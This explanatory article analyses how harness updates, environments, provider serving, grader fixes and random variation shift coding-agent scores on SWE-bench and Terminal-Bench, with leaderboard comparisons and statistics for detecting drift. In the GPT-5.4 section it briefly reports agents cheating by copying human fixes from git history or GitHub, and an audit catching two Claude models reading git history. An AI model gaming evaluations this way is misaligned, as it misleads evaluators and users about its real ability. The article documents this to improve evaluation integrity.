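# How harness changes, tool versions and silent model updates shift coding-agent scores

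## What a coding-agent score measures and what can change beneath it

A coding agent is a large language model connected to software that lets it read files, run commands, edit code and try again. Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming tasks that a script can mark as solved or unsolved. The main score is usually the pass rate, the share of tasks the agent solves in one pass through the set (a run). Leaderboards list this score next to the model's name.

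A coding agent's score depends on more than the model. The software around the model is the harness, which many sources call a scaffold. It supplies the system prompt and tools, keeps the conversation history, retries after errors and stops the work. The agent works in an environment, usually a Docker container, which has its own isolated files and packages. The model often runs on the hardware of a provider, a company that serves it over an API. A grader, made of tests and scripts, marks each task as solved or not. All of these can change while the name on the leaderboard stays the same. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers regularly report a drop in quality after a harness update and attribute it to the model.

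### Three benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each taken from a resolved GitHub issue, usually a bug report, in one of 12 open-source Python repositories. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks from the older SWE-bench to select these 500. The grader runs the repository's own tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it, along with tests that passed both times.

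*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) works the same way on longer tasks. It contains 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories. Of these, 731 are public, 276 come from startups' private code, and 858 stay hidden for later checks. The reference solutions change an average of 107 lines of code across four files.

Terminal-Bench consists of hand-written command-line tasks, such as compiling a program, training a model or configuring a server. Each task contains an instruction, a container, a set of tests and a worked solution, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). The tests check the state of the container after the agent finishes. Version 2.0 had 89 tasks and version 4.0 (August 2026) has 66, according to Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*.

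Both SWE-bench sets have lost credibility since their release. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI called Verified increasingly contaminated, meaning that its tasks or their solutions have entered training data, and recommended Pro instead. OpenAI then audited Pro, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of its tasks are broken, and withdrew the recommendation. These flaws make both sets much less reliable as measures of absolute skill, but they matter less for detecting a shift in one system's score, because the same flawed tasks are in both runs. However, tasks that no agent can solve or that every model has memorised will show little of any shift.

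### One task, from issue to score

One of the 500 Verified tasks comes from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra. The issue reports that the function `kernS` crashes on the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)` because the code reads a variable before giving it a value.

The evaluator first starts a container that holds SymPy as it stood before the fix, and chooses how to configure it. In *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, describes using a bare Linux container without network access and deleting all later git history so that the agent can't look up the human solution. A different package version or less memory can make a task harder or impossible. If a task uses the internet, it can change even when the container stays the same. *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* (Merrill and Shaw, 2025) describes an early Terminal-Bench task that involved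 downloading a YouTube video, where a working solution could fail the next day because YouTube kept changing its defences against bots.

Next the harness writes the prompt. Epoch AI's version contains the issue text, the repository, the token budget, the available tools and an instruction not to modify the tests. Deleting that instruction could lower a score, because the repository's original tests determine the grade, and without it a model might rename a method during a sensible restructuring of the code and fail them.

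The harness sends the prompt to an endpoint, which is one model as one provider serves it at one API address. The request can also include settings such as the temperature (how much randomness goes into choosing each word) and, for many models, the reasoning effort. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, which documents the loop inside Claude Code, explains that if the developer sets no effort level, the model's default applies. If the provider changes that default, the change affects everyone who hasn't set a level. The provider's software then puts the messages in the format that the model learned in training (the chat template) and computes the reply on particular hardware. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* lists outdated templates, different inference engines and output limits below the advertised ones among the reasons the same open-weight model scores differently from one provider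 to another.

For the SymPy task, a sensible first reply is a tool call that runs a short script to reproduce the crash. The harness has to recognise that call before it can run it. The maintainers of SWE-bench compare models with their own minimal harness, mini-SWE-agent. Its 1.x releases extract the command from the model's text, while its 2.x releases use the API's structured tool calling. The 1.x releases also set the temperature to zero where the model supports it, and the 2.x releases leave it unset. The maintainers warn that results from the two series are not necessarily comparable. Harness designers also choose what happens when the harness can't read a reply. According to *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025), mini-SWE-agent adds an error message to the conversation and continues. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that some models often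 failed a trial (one attempt at one task) because they could not call the available tools at all.

The harness runs the script and returns the output, here an error trace that names the offending line. It appends this output to the history and, as Ben Sghaier and colleagues describe, sends the entire history with every new request. A small change in how the harness returns output therefore changes every later request. SWE-agent, a well-known harness, shows files 100 lines at a time; with a window of 50 or 500 lines, the model would be working from different text. When the history grows long, a harness may also compress old turns to save space and lose a detail that matters later.

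The cycle then repeats. The model opens the file, edits it and runs the script again. In Anthropic's loop the work ends when the model replies without a tool call, and in mini-SWE-agent when a command prints an agreed marker. Or the agent hits a limit, and these vary enormously:

- Deng and colleagues allowed 50 turns per task.
- Ben Sghaier and colleagues allowed 600 seconds.
- Epoch AI allows 2 million fresh tokens and 20 million cached ones, then grades whatever state the code is in.
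- Terminal-Bench 4.0 allows eight hours.

A time limit makes the score depend on how fast the provider responds. If a busy endpoint returns the same replies more slowly, the agent has time for fewer turns.

Finally, the grader applies the agent's edits to the repository and runs tests the agent has never seen. For SymPy, one test checks that `kernS` now returns the right expression, others check that nothing else broke, and all of them must pass. This task is fair, but OpenAI also found a task in the original SWE-bench, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, whose test required a deprecation warning with exact wording that the issue never mentioned. If that test were loosened, a patch that had failed only because of the wording would pass unchanged.

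The evaluator then averages over the tasks, but the number of tasks varies between evaluators. Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 because the other 16 don't run reliably on its machines. It reports that OpenAI used 477 to evaluate GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 to evaluate Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The effect here is probably tiny. Epoch AI calculates that dropping its 16 tasks would move GPT-5 Mini from 59.9% to 59.8% on SWE-bench's own leaderboard.

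### The score as a function

Write $M$ for the model's weights, $V$ for the serving, $H$ for the harness, $E$ for the environment, $T$ for a set of $N$ tasks and $G$ for the grader. Let $Y_t$ be 1 if the agent solves task $t$ and 0 if it doesn't. The published score is

$$\hat S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t \in T} Y_t, \qquad \Pr(Y_t = 1) = p_t(M, V, H, E, G).$$

Behind the published $\hat S$ lies an expected score, the average of the $p_t$, which no one observes directly:

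$$S(M,V,H,E,T,G) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t \in T} p_t.$$

A published score can change for three reasons. The first is random variation: the agent takes a slightly different path on each attempt, which changes $\hat S$ but not $S$. The second is measurement drift, a lasting shift in $S$ caused by $V$, $H$, $E$, $T$ or $G$ while the weights stay the same. The third is a real change in the model, which is a shift in $S$ caused by $M$.

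The function is not a sum of separate contributions. Epoch AI reports that switching the harness moved Kimi K2 Thinking further than it moved GPT-5, so there is no such thing as "the harness effect" without a model attached to it. The parts also tend to change in bundles. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its harness, its environments and its token limits for SWE-bench Verified in one go, evaluated key models again, and saw scores improve significantly. From the totals alone, no one can say how much of that gain each change produced. (Epoch AI announced the upgrade, gave it a new version number and by default plots only results from after it, which is about as well as an evaluator can handle the matter.)

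From version 4.0, Terminal-Bench uses its version numbers to show which parts of this function have changed. A change in the first digit means that the tasks, the prompts or the agent's environment have changed, so evaluators must run the agents again. A change in the second digit means that only the grader has changed, so regrading the stored work is enough. A change in the third digit covers matters such as documentation, and old results remain valid. Regrading is possible because, since Terminal-Bench 3.0, the grader has run in its own container on files saved from the agent's container. The version numbers cover $E$, $T$ and $G$, but they can't cover $V$, which the provider controls.

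### Silent updates

A silent update is an unannounced change to a served model or hosted agent that keeps the same public name. It sometimes means a different model, though users often talk as if it always does.

If the provider puts new weights behind the old name, for instance after further training, $M$ has clearly changed. A change in numerical precision is harder to classify. A provider can store each weight with fewer bits, which saves memory and speeds up replies but introduces small rounding errors that may change the course of a long trial. The rounded weights are different numbers, but it makes more sense to count this as a change in serving, since the trained model is the same and restoring the precision restores its behaviour.

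A lower default for reasoning effort is also a change in serving, since the weights stay the same but the model uses fewer tokens on each step. An evaluator can guard against this by always setting the effort explicitly, provided the setting reaches the provider running the model. When Epoch AI requested the open-weight model gpt-oss through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, the correct effort setting did not reach Amazon Bedrock, and the low, medium and high levels all performed the same.

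A routing change can affect only the serving, or it can change the model too. If the provider sends requests to other machines that hold the same weights, only the serving has changed, and any effect is likely to be small. If it sends some requests to another model, the model has changed for those requests, even though no one has retrained anything. The score is then a weighted average of the two models' scores. If four-fifths of the trials run on a model that solves 62% of tasks and one-fifth on a model that solves 42%, the leaderboard shows 58%.

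When an agent is hosted or updates itself, its harness can also change. Ben Sghaier and colleagues describe a session of Qwen Code, an open-source agent from Alibaba, in which the harness updated itself without any action by the user. Such updates are not rare, because harness projects often publish several releases a week. For their own experiment, the researchers ran the model on their own server to rule out silent changes to it.

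The classification matters to anyone who wants to infer something about the model from the score, or to know whose change to undo. Someone who just wants working code can ignore it, since the agent got worse either way.

### A drop from 62% to 58%

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator runs an agent on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified in March, and it solves 310 of them, or 62%. In June, with the same model name and harness name, the agent solves 290, or 58%.

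The harness may have updated itself in April to a release that cuts off long command output, so the model no longer sees the line that identifies the error. The evaluator may have moved the containers to smaller machines, where heavy test suites run out of memory before the agent can check its fix. The provider may have lowered the default reasoning effort, which the evaluator never set, or replaced the weights served under the same model name. Any one of these changes could cause a net loss of 20 tasks. Only the new weights would be a change in the model, and the other three would be measurement drift.

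Truncated output and killed processes leave traces in each trial's log. Lower effort and new weights are much harder to tell apart, because the evaluator sees both only as different replies from the same endpoint.

It's also possible that nothing changed. If the trials are independent, the variance of the score is $\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_t p_t(1-p_t)$, so tasks that the agent always solves or never solves add nothing to it. Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, and always solves or always fails each of the other 400. The gap between two runs then has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, and a four-point drop would be rare. If the agent instead has a 60% chance on every task, the standard deviation is about 3.1 points, and a four-point drop would not be unusual. One run in March and another in June can't show which case applies. To find out, the evaluator would have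 to run the unchanged system several times.

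## Published leaderboard scores for the same model

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 has at least seven published scores on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark built by Deng and colleagues. The lowest, 45.9%, is on Scale AI's leaderboard. Joobandi (2026) published three more in *Auggie tops SWE-Bench Pro* on behalf of Augment Code, which sells the coding agent Auggie. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, ran the model for its own dashboard, and its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* also quotes Anthropic's reported score.

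The highest score, 55.4%, has no clear origin. Quesma (2026) lists it for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a chart of SWE-Bench Pro results and labels it self-reported. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) takes the same figure from Morph, a company that sells a search tool for coding agents. Morph's page no longer shows it for Claude Code.

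| Score | Harness | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| 45.9% | SWE-agent | Deng and colleagues |
| 49.8% | Claude Code | Joobandi |
| 50.2% | Cursor | Joobandi |
| 51.4% | Terminus 2 | CAIS |
| 51.6% | not stated | Anthropic, quoted by CAIS |
| 51.8% | Auggie | Joobandi |
| 55.4% | Claude Code | Quesma, from a self-report |

Claude Code leads SWE-agent by 9.5 points on the higher of its two scores, 55.4%, and by 3.9 points on the lower. Only the lower score comes from a named evaluator, which sells a rival product. Without the 55.4%, the remaining scores span 5.9 points.

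Scale AI has also published three scores for OpenAI's GPT-5: 23.3% in the text of its leaderboard page, 36.3% on an earlier leaderboard, and 41.8% in the current table. Deng and colleagues raised the turn limit from 50 to 250, which probably explains much of the rise from 23.3%. The rise from 36.3% to 41.8% is harder to explain, because both entries appear to come from SWE-agent with high reasoning effort and 250 turns, and four other models have the same score on both leaderboards. Deng and colleagues described the earlier results as initial runs that might change, so someone probably repeated or regraded GPT-5's run.

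The current table also mixes harnesses. Its top five entries ran in mini-SWE-agent, while Claude Opus 4.5, in sixth place, ran in SWE-agent. This makes it harder to tell how much Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.6, improved on 4.5. Opus 4.6 scores 6.0 points higher in Scale AI's table, but the harness changed along with the model. CAIS used Terminus 2 for both models and found a 5.3-point improvement. Anthropic's own scores for the two models differ by only 1.8 points.

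The spread is wider for GPT-5.4. OpenAI reports 57.7%. CAIS tried to reproduce that score and got 54.7% in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding agent, and 50.5% in Terminus 2. Scale AI reports 59.1%, using mini-SWE-agent. The amount of tooling can't explain the spread, because the lowest and highest scores came from Terminus 2 and mini-SWE-agent, which both give the model little more than a command line. Cheating may explain part of the gap. CAIS documented agents copying the human fix from the repository's git history or from GitHub, and it blocked both routes before its runs. According to Morph, Scale AI has not published whether it did the same for its mini-SWE-agent runs. But Morph also cites an audit that caught two Claude models reading the git history and did not flag GPT-5.4, so most of the 8.6-point gap remains unexplained.

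### Terminal-Bench scores for pairs of model and harness

Terminal-Bench lists both the model and the harness for every score. In *Position*, Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) collected nine of its entries for Claude Opus 4.6. The model solved 58.0% of the tasks in Claude Code, 62.9% in Terminus 2 (the benchmark's own harness) and 79.8% in ForgeCode, a third-party agent.

The harnesses account for only part of that 21.8-point spread. In May 2026 Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 of the 89 tasks, and the score of Claude Code with Opus 4.6 rose by 12.1%, the largest gain among the harness-model pairs it compared. The faulty tasks had evidently lowered this pair's score more than the others'.

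On the repaired tasks, Terminal-Bench lists GPT-5.5 at 83.4% in Codex CLI and 78.2% in Terminus 2, a gap of 5.2 points. It lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 83.1% in Claude Code and 80.4% in Terminus 2, a gap of 2.7 points. These gaps are much smaller, though the models are also newer and stronger. For the older tasks, Vals AI, which runs its own evaluations, reports 73.2% for GPT-5.5 in Terminus 2 in *Terminal-Bench 2.0*. So the same model in the same named harness has two scores that differ by 5.0 points, about as much as the difference from switching to Codex CLI.

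Reasoning effort can remain unknown even when a score is listed with both the model and the harness. Epoch AI notes that some harnesses fix this setting or adjust it as they run, and that an evaluator can neither correct this nor find out what the setting was.

### Epoch AI's survey of benchmarking choices

In *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI divides the causes of differences between scores for the same model into benchmark setup and model access. Setup covers the prompt, sampling settings, harness, environment and grading. Access covers everything between the evaluator's request and the model's reply: the API, any service that forwards requests, and the provider, including its software and hardware.

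Epoch AI found that the harness was the largest factor in the setup. On SWE-bench Verified, switching harnesses changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model, by up to 15. The chart behind these figures covers three harnesses, with scores from about 55% to 72%, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Epoch AI adds that weaker models depend more on the harness. The CAIS results fit this. GPT-5.4 scored 4.2 points higher with Codex CLI than with Terminus 2, while the much smaller GPT-5.4 nano scored 14.7 points higher.

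Prompts and sampling settings vary even on a simple test. Epoch AI compared four popular programs that run GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. Their prompts are worded differently, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on the open-weight model gpt-oss, its average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Repeating a single configuration gave about the same range, so the experiment detected no effect of the prompt. Epoch AI expects prompts to matter more for agents. It rates the influence of the environment as moderate, unless the environment is broken or lets the agent cheat.

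The choice of API alone can change a model's score. Epoch AI cites two examples, both based on the developers' own figures. OpenAI reported gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its Responses API instead of Chat Completions, the standard format that most providers support. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference between its own API and the standard format on tau-bench, a test in which the agent deals with a simulated user.

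The choice of provider made an even larger difference. Epoch AI ran several open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers and averaged four runs for each. By The Decoder's reading of Epoch AI's chart, GLM-4.6 scored around 80% at two of the 15 providers and below 40% at two others. Some providers rejected requests because of rate limits, and some sent empty or truncated replies. Occasionally a request timed out after ten minutes, or the model repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. Fireworks was one of the two best providers when Epoch AI called it directly, but its replies through OpenRouter included rate-limit errors and truncated text.

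These figures overstate how much answer quality varied. Epoch AI was testing the providers, so it retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as a wrong answer if it still failed. Much of the gap between 80% and 40% could therefore come from requests that never got a proper answer. For its own leaderboard, Epoch AI makes sure that no errors remain before it publishes a score, except in pathological cases.

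Such failures may lower a coding agent's score more than a quiz score, though, because each trial takes many requests. Suppose 1% of replies come back empty and the harness gives up when this happens. About 40% of trials with 50 requests would end early. A harness that retries would lose almost none of them, so the damage from a bad provider depends on the harness.

Epoch AI also found that providers served the recent GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3, and says that launch bugs usually get fixed over time. Evaluators want to test a model as soon as it comes out, so an open-weight model's first scores may be too low, and later scores may be higher even if the weights haven't changed.

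Epoch AI calls the harness the biggest influence on the result in one part of an article and the provider the biggest in another. Its evidence can't show which is larger, because the harness figures come from SWE-bench Verified and the provider figures come from GPQA-Diamond and tau-bench.

Epoch AI's SWE-bench Verified scores rose after its February 2026 upgrade. Its public changelog records the upgrade but gives no before-and-after figures for individual models, so readers can't convert old scores into new ones. The changelog lists three smaller updates by 6 March, none of which Epoch AI expected to change existing scores. One added results from Claude Code and Codex, so a single model can now have several scores on Epoch AI's page too.

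### Why these gaps are weak evidence about cause

Scale AI scored Claude Opus 4.5 at 45.9% using SWE-agent, while CAIS scored it at 51.4% using Terminus 2. Other test conditions also differed. CAIS hid the git history, blocked GitHub, limited each trial to 100 minutes and gave each container eight processors and 16 GB of memory. Scale AI's page lists a turn limit but no machine sizes. The two evaluators may also have run the model at different times or with different settings.

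In the notation introduced earlier, with subscripts $A$ and $B$ for the two entries and $\varepsilon$ for random variation,

$$\hat S_A - \hat S_B = S(M,V_A,H_A,E_A,T_A,G_A) - S(M,V_B,H_B,E_B,T_B,G_B) + \varepsilon_A - \varepsilon_B.$$

The leaderboard gives only the number on the left. Attributing all of it to $H$ assumes that the other parts had no effect or that their effects cancelled out. It sometimes helps a little to know whether a difference would raise or lower the score. For example, CAIS removed two ways to cheat, which should if anything have lowered its score, so cheating probably doesn't explain its higher result.

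Random variation is hard to remove because many entries seem to come from a single run. Scale AI gives margins of about 3.6 points for most of its higher scores, but it calculates them from the pass rate and the number of tasks, using a binomial formula, rather than from repeated runs. Within those margins, the five scores between 49.8% and 51.8% in the table above are indistinguishable. Terminal-Bench handles random variation better because its standard command runs every task five times.

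Choosing which result to submit adds a bias that more tasks won't remove. Suppose one run has a standard deviation of 1 point, as in the earlier example of an agent with 100 uncertain tasks. If a company tries five equally good configurations and publishes the best score, that score will be about 1.2 points too high on average. Real configurations are not equally good, and a company can keep adjusting its harness to the public tasks until the score goes up. Epoch AI warns that customising the harness for each model encourages this kind of tuning. Joobandi's comparison has a milder version of the problem. Augment Code ran three products on the same model, and its own came first, 2.1 points ahead of Claude Code. The result may be fair, but Augment Code knew its own product best and had an obvious reason to publish a result in its favour.

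### The argument over disclosing the harness

Zhang and colleagues argue that scores on long agentic tasks can't be used to compare models unless the evaluator discloses the harness. Readers treat the same score as a property of the model, a sign of the field's progress and a property of the whole agent, but it is well defined only as a property of the whole agent. To compare models properly, an evaluator can run them all in one specified harness, which gives a ranking that holds for that harness. The evaluator can also run several models in several harnesses and report how much of the variation in scores comes from the model and how much from the harness.

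They also make the stronger claim that, among models of similar ability, the harness often matters at least as much as the model. Their leaderboard evidence for this is thin. They note that six leading models span 4.9 points in Scale AI's harness, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 alone gains 9.5 points in Claude Code. The 9.5-point gain depends on the untraced 55.4% score. With Joobandi's score for Claude Code, the gain is only 3.9 points, less than the span between the models. Choosing models of similar ability also keeps the differences between them small. Their controlled experiment is a better test of the claim. The case for disclosure doesn't depend on this claim, because a 4-point effect can reorder models that lie within 5 points of each other.

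One objection is that nobody writes software with a bare model. A leaderboard of whole products helps developers choose between Codex and Claude Code by showing which works better. Gorinova and colleagues similarly argue that a coding agent is a composite system and should be benchmarked as one. They point out that a supposedly neutral harness can suit one model better than another, because a model may have learned particular conventions for using tools during training. The launch chart for Terminal-Bench 3.0 mostly follows the product approach. It lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex at 34.4% and Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code at 33.8%. It also lists GLM 5.2 at 5.1% in Claude Code, which is made by a different company, and readers can't tell from the chart how much of that low score is due to the pairing.

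Zhang and colleagues accept that the harness is part of what people deploy, but argue that readers still use leaderboards to rank models, which requires separating the model's contribution from the harness's. Epoch AI recommends using a standard harness to compare models, and testing leading products to find out what the best systems can do, which seems right.

A ranking of products needs disclosure just as much as a ranking of models does, because harnesses change so often that "Claude Code" without a version number doesn't identify one product. Gorinova and colleagues want leaderboards to require the harness version and at least one extra test in which the submitter changes something other than the model. Disclosure won't prevent every abuse. Zhang and colleagues concede that a submitter can pick a favorable harness and describe it accurately.

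### What an entry must record

Zhang and colleagues propose a "harness card" with seven groups of fields, which cover the harness and its limits in detail. It has no field for the provider or the number of runs. Gorinova and colleagues ask for the model, the harness version, a hash that identifies the environment, and the version of the task set. The cases above call for a longer list:

| Part | Fields |
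|---|---|
| Model | exact identifier, including any date; for open weights, a hash of the files |
| Serving | provider, API and any forwarding service; reasoning effort, temperature and output limit; dates of the trials |
| Harness | version or commit; system prompt; tools and their formats; context compression; retry, self-checking and stopping rules |
| Environment | container image hash; processors and memory; network access; visible git history; limits on turns, time, tokens and cost |
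| Task set | version; list of excluded tasks |
| Grader | version; time limits; any changes to the tests |
| Runs | trials per task; treatment of API errors; configurations tried before publication; result and log of every trial |

Readers can attribute a score gap between two entries to the model only if every field outside the model row matches, apart from the logs and results, and to the harness only if the same is true outside the harness row. Most published entries fall well short of this standard. For example, the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard lists the agent, the model, their makers, the date and the score, but has no column for the harness version.

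The serving row is the hardest to complete. An evaluator can record the settings in each request, but not whether the provider applied them or which software and hardware produced the reply. For a hosted model, the dates of the trials are often the only substitute for a version number.

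## Repeated runs with nothing changed

To judge the drop from 62% to 58%, an evaluator needs to rerun the same tasks with the same model, harness and environment. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much scores vary when nothing changes, using 120 runs on SWE-bench Verified, or 60,000 trials.

The study used three open-weight models: Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (Qwen3-32B with further training on coding tasks) and Mistral's Devstral-2. Each ran in two harnesses, the researchers' own minimal nano-agent and the more complex R2E-Gym. Each model-harness pair ran ten times at its usual temperature and ten times at temperature 0. The table gives the average score and the standard deviation between runs.

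| Model | Harness | Usual temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

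For each row at a given temperature, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, and three of the six at temperature 0 exceeded 1.5.

The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation √2 times that of either score, which puts it between 1.0 and 2.5 points for the agents in the table. For the steadiest agent, a four-point drop would almost never happen by chance. For the least steady one, about one pair of runs in nine would differ by at least four points in either direction.

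These models are well behind the current leaders, and neither harness compresses its history. Compression could add variation. The experiment is somewhat reassuring about hosted models, though. Devstral-2 ran through Mistral's API and the other two ran on the researchers' own machines, but its standard deviations, from 1.1 to 1.7 points, are within the range of theirs.

### From one word to a different patch

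Results on individual tasks vary a lot between runs, which the overall scores don't show. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solves 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Given five attempts, it solves 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time. So for more than a third of the tasks, the result depends on which attempt the evaluator records.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on all the text before it. Once two trials differ by one token, the model is continuing two different texts. With DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent at its usual temperature, the median pair of trials first differed at the fifth token.

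Bjarnason and colleagues follow one such split in a task from Django, a Python web framework. The agent, Qwen3-32B in nano-agent, had to add an iteration method to the class that divides lists into pages. Two trials at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens, then diverged. In the first, the model wrote that it would search for the class, and its first command searched a single file at a path it had assumed. That trial ended with the new method in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax. In the second, the model wrote that it would check the Django source code, and its first command searched a whole directory. The agent then read more of the code, found the right place and solved the task.

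One pair of trials can't prove that the wording decided the outcome, because the first trial might have gone wrong later anyway. Restarting the agent many times from token 94 with each wording would test that. The example does show how quickly a trivial difference in wording can lead to a different command, after which the agent sees different output.

### Why temperature 0 doesn't make runs identical

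At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, so the same request should get the same reply. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering post from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why replies can still differ. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1.

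A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The batch size can change how the server splits up long sums, so the same request can produce slightly different probabilities at different times. When two tokens are almost tied, this difference can change which one ranks higher. Reproducing the entire batch would reproduce the result, but an API customer can't control other users' requests.

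An evaluator who runs the server can replace these calculations with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. The environment can still vary between runs. For example, Pytest, the usual Python testing tool, prints how long the tests took, so the same command can return different text to the model.

In the reruns, temperature 0 only delayed the split between runs. In nano-agent, the median split moved from token 5 to token 56 for DeepSWE-preview and from token 9 to token 32 for Qwen3-32B, still within the first 1% of a trial. The standard deviations in the table stayed the same or rose. The increases may be chance, because ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but nothing suggests that the scores became steadier.

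DeepSWE-preview also lost 11.0 points in one harness and 15.2 in the other at temperature 0. An evaluator who chose that setting to stabilise scores would have got a much worse agent whose scores varied just as much. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, partly because it changes the behaviour under study.

### Another run or another set of tasks

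Reruns measure run variation, which is how much the score changes when the agent attempts the same tasks again. They can't measure task-sampling variation, which is how much the score would change if the benchmark's makers had picked 500 other tasks of the same kind. Miller shows that the two variances add up. With $p_t$ as the agent's chance of solving task $t$,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat S) = \frac{1}{N}\Big(\mathrm{Var}(p_t) + \mathrm{E}\big[p_t(1-p_t)\big]\Big).$$

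The first term reflects how much the tasks differ in difficulty for this agent, and the second is run variation. For tasks that an agent either passes or fails, the sum in the large brackets equals $S(1-S)$, which gives the usual standard error of a pass rate:

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat S) = \sqrt{\frac{\hat S(1-\hat S)}{N}}.$$

For Devstral-2, which scored 63.5% on 500 tasks, this formula gives a standard error of 2.2 points. The ten reruns had a standard deviation of 1.1 points. Because variance is the square of the standard deviation, variation between runs accounts for only about a quarter of the total variance. The rest comes from the choice of tasks, and more reruns would not reduce it.

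Only run variation matters for detecting drift, because the tasks are the same before and after. A ranking of models must also account for task sampling, because readers want to know which model is better at programming, not just at these 500 tasks. The same applies to any claim that a four-point drop on a benchmark shows a drop in general programming ability.

Confusing variation between runs with variation between tasks can make a result look much more certain than it is. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that an evaluator needs about 9 runs per agent to detect a two-point difference and 36 to detect a one-point difference, assuming a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Those figures cover only variation between runs. After 36 runs per agent, an evaluator could be fairly sure that one agent was a point better on these tasks but still not know which would score higher on 500 new ones.

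In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) finds that task sampling matters less when the two systems being compared are closely related, because the same tasks tend to be hard for both. He used SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that started from the same model. The standard error of the difference in their scores due to task sampling was about a sixth of that due to run variation. In such a comparison, averaging over repeated runs removes most of the noise.

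On small benchmarks, task sampling can leave even a large improvement uncertain. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that further training raised a model's result on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 60 to 73 of 89 tasks. That is a gain of 14.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.8 to 26.8. The calculation treats the two results as coming from separate sets of tasks. Comparing them task by task would probably have narrowed the interval.

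### Comparing two runs task by task

Suppose two runs cover the same $n$ tasks. Let $b$ be the number that only the first run solved and $c$ the number that only the second run solved. Tasks with the same outcome in both runs cancel out, so the difference in pass rate is

$$D = \frac{b-c}{n}.$$

Each task contributes +1, 0 or −1 to this difference. Miller's formula for paired scores then gives, apart from a negligible correction,

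$$\mathrm{SE}(D) = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c) - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{f}{n}}, \qquad f = \frac{b+c}{n}.$$

Here $f$ is the flip rate, the share of tasks whose outcome differs between the runs. The approximation works when the difference is small. If nothing has changed, every task has the same $p_t$ in both runs, so the formula estimates run variation with no contribution from task sampling.

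McNemar's test uses the same counts to check whether the flips favor losses or gains. If the system hasn't changed, a flipped task is as likely to be a loss as a gain, so the $b+c$ flips behave like fair coin tosses. The exact test gives the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. For larger counts, $(b-c)/\sqrt{b+c}$ is approximately standard normal, so a value beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level.

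The totals alone can't show whether the hypothetical drop from 310 to 290 solved tasks is more than run-to-run variation. If 42 tasks went from solved to unsolved and 22 went the other way, McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.02. If the numbers were 60 and 40, the drop would be the same size but the p-value would be about 0.06. Both cases are realistic, since the standard deviations in the table imply that about 12% of tasks change result between runs for Devstral-2 in nano-agent and about 22% for DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym. The test requires per-task results from both runs, so an evaluator who kept only the March total can't use it.

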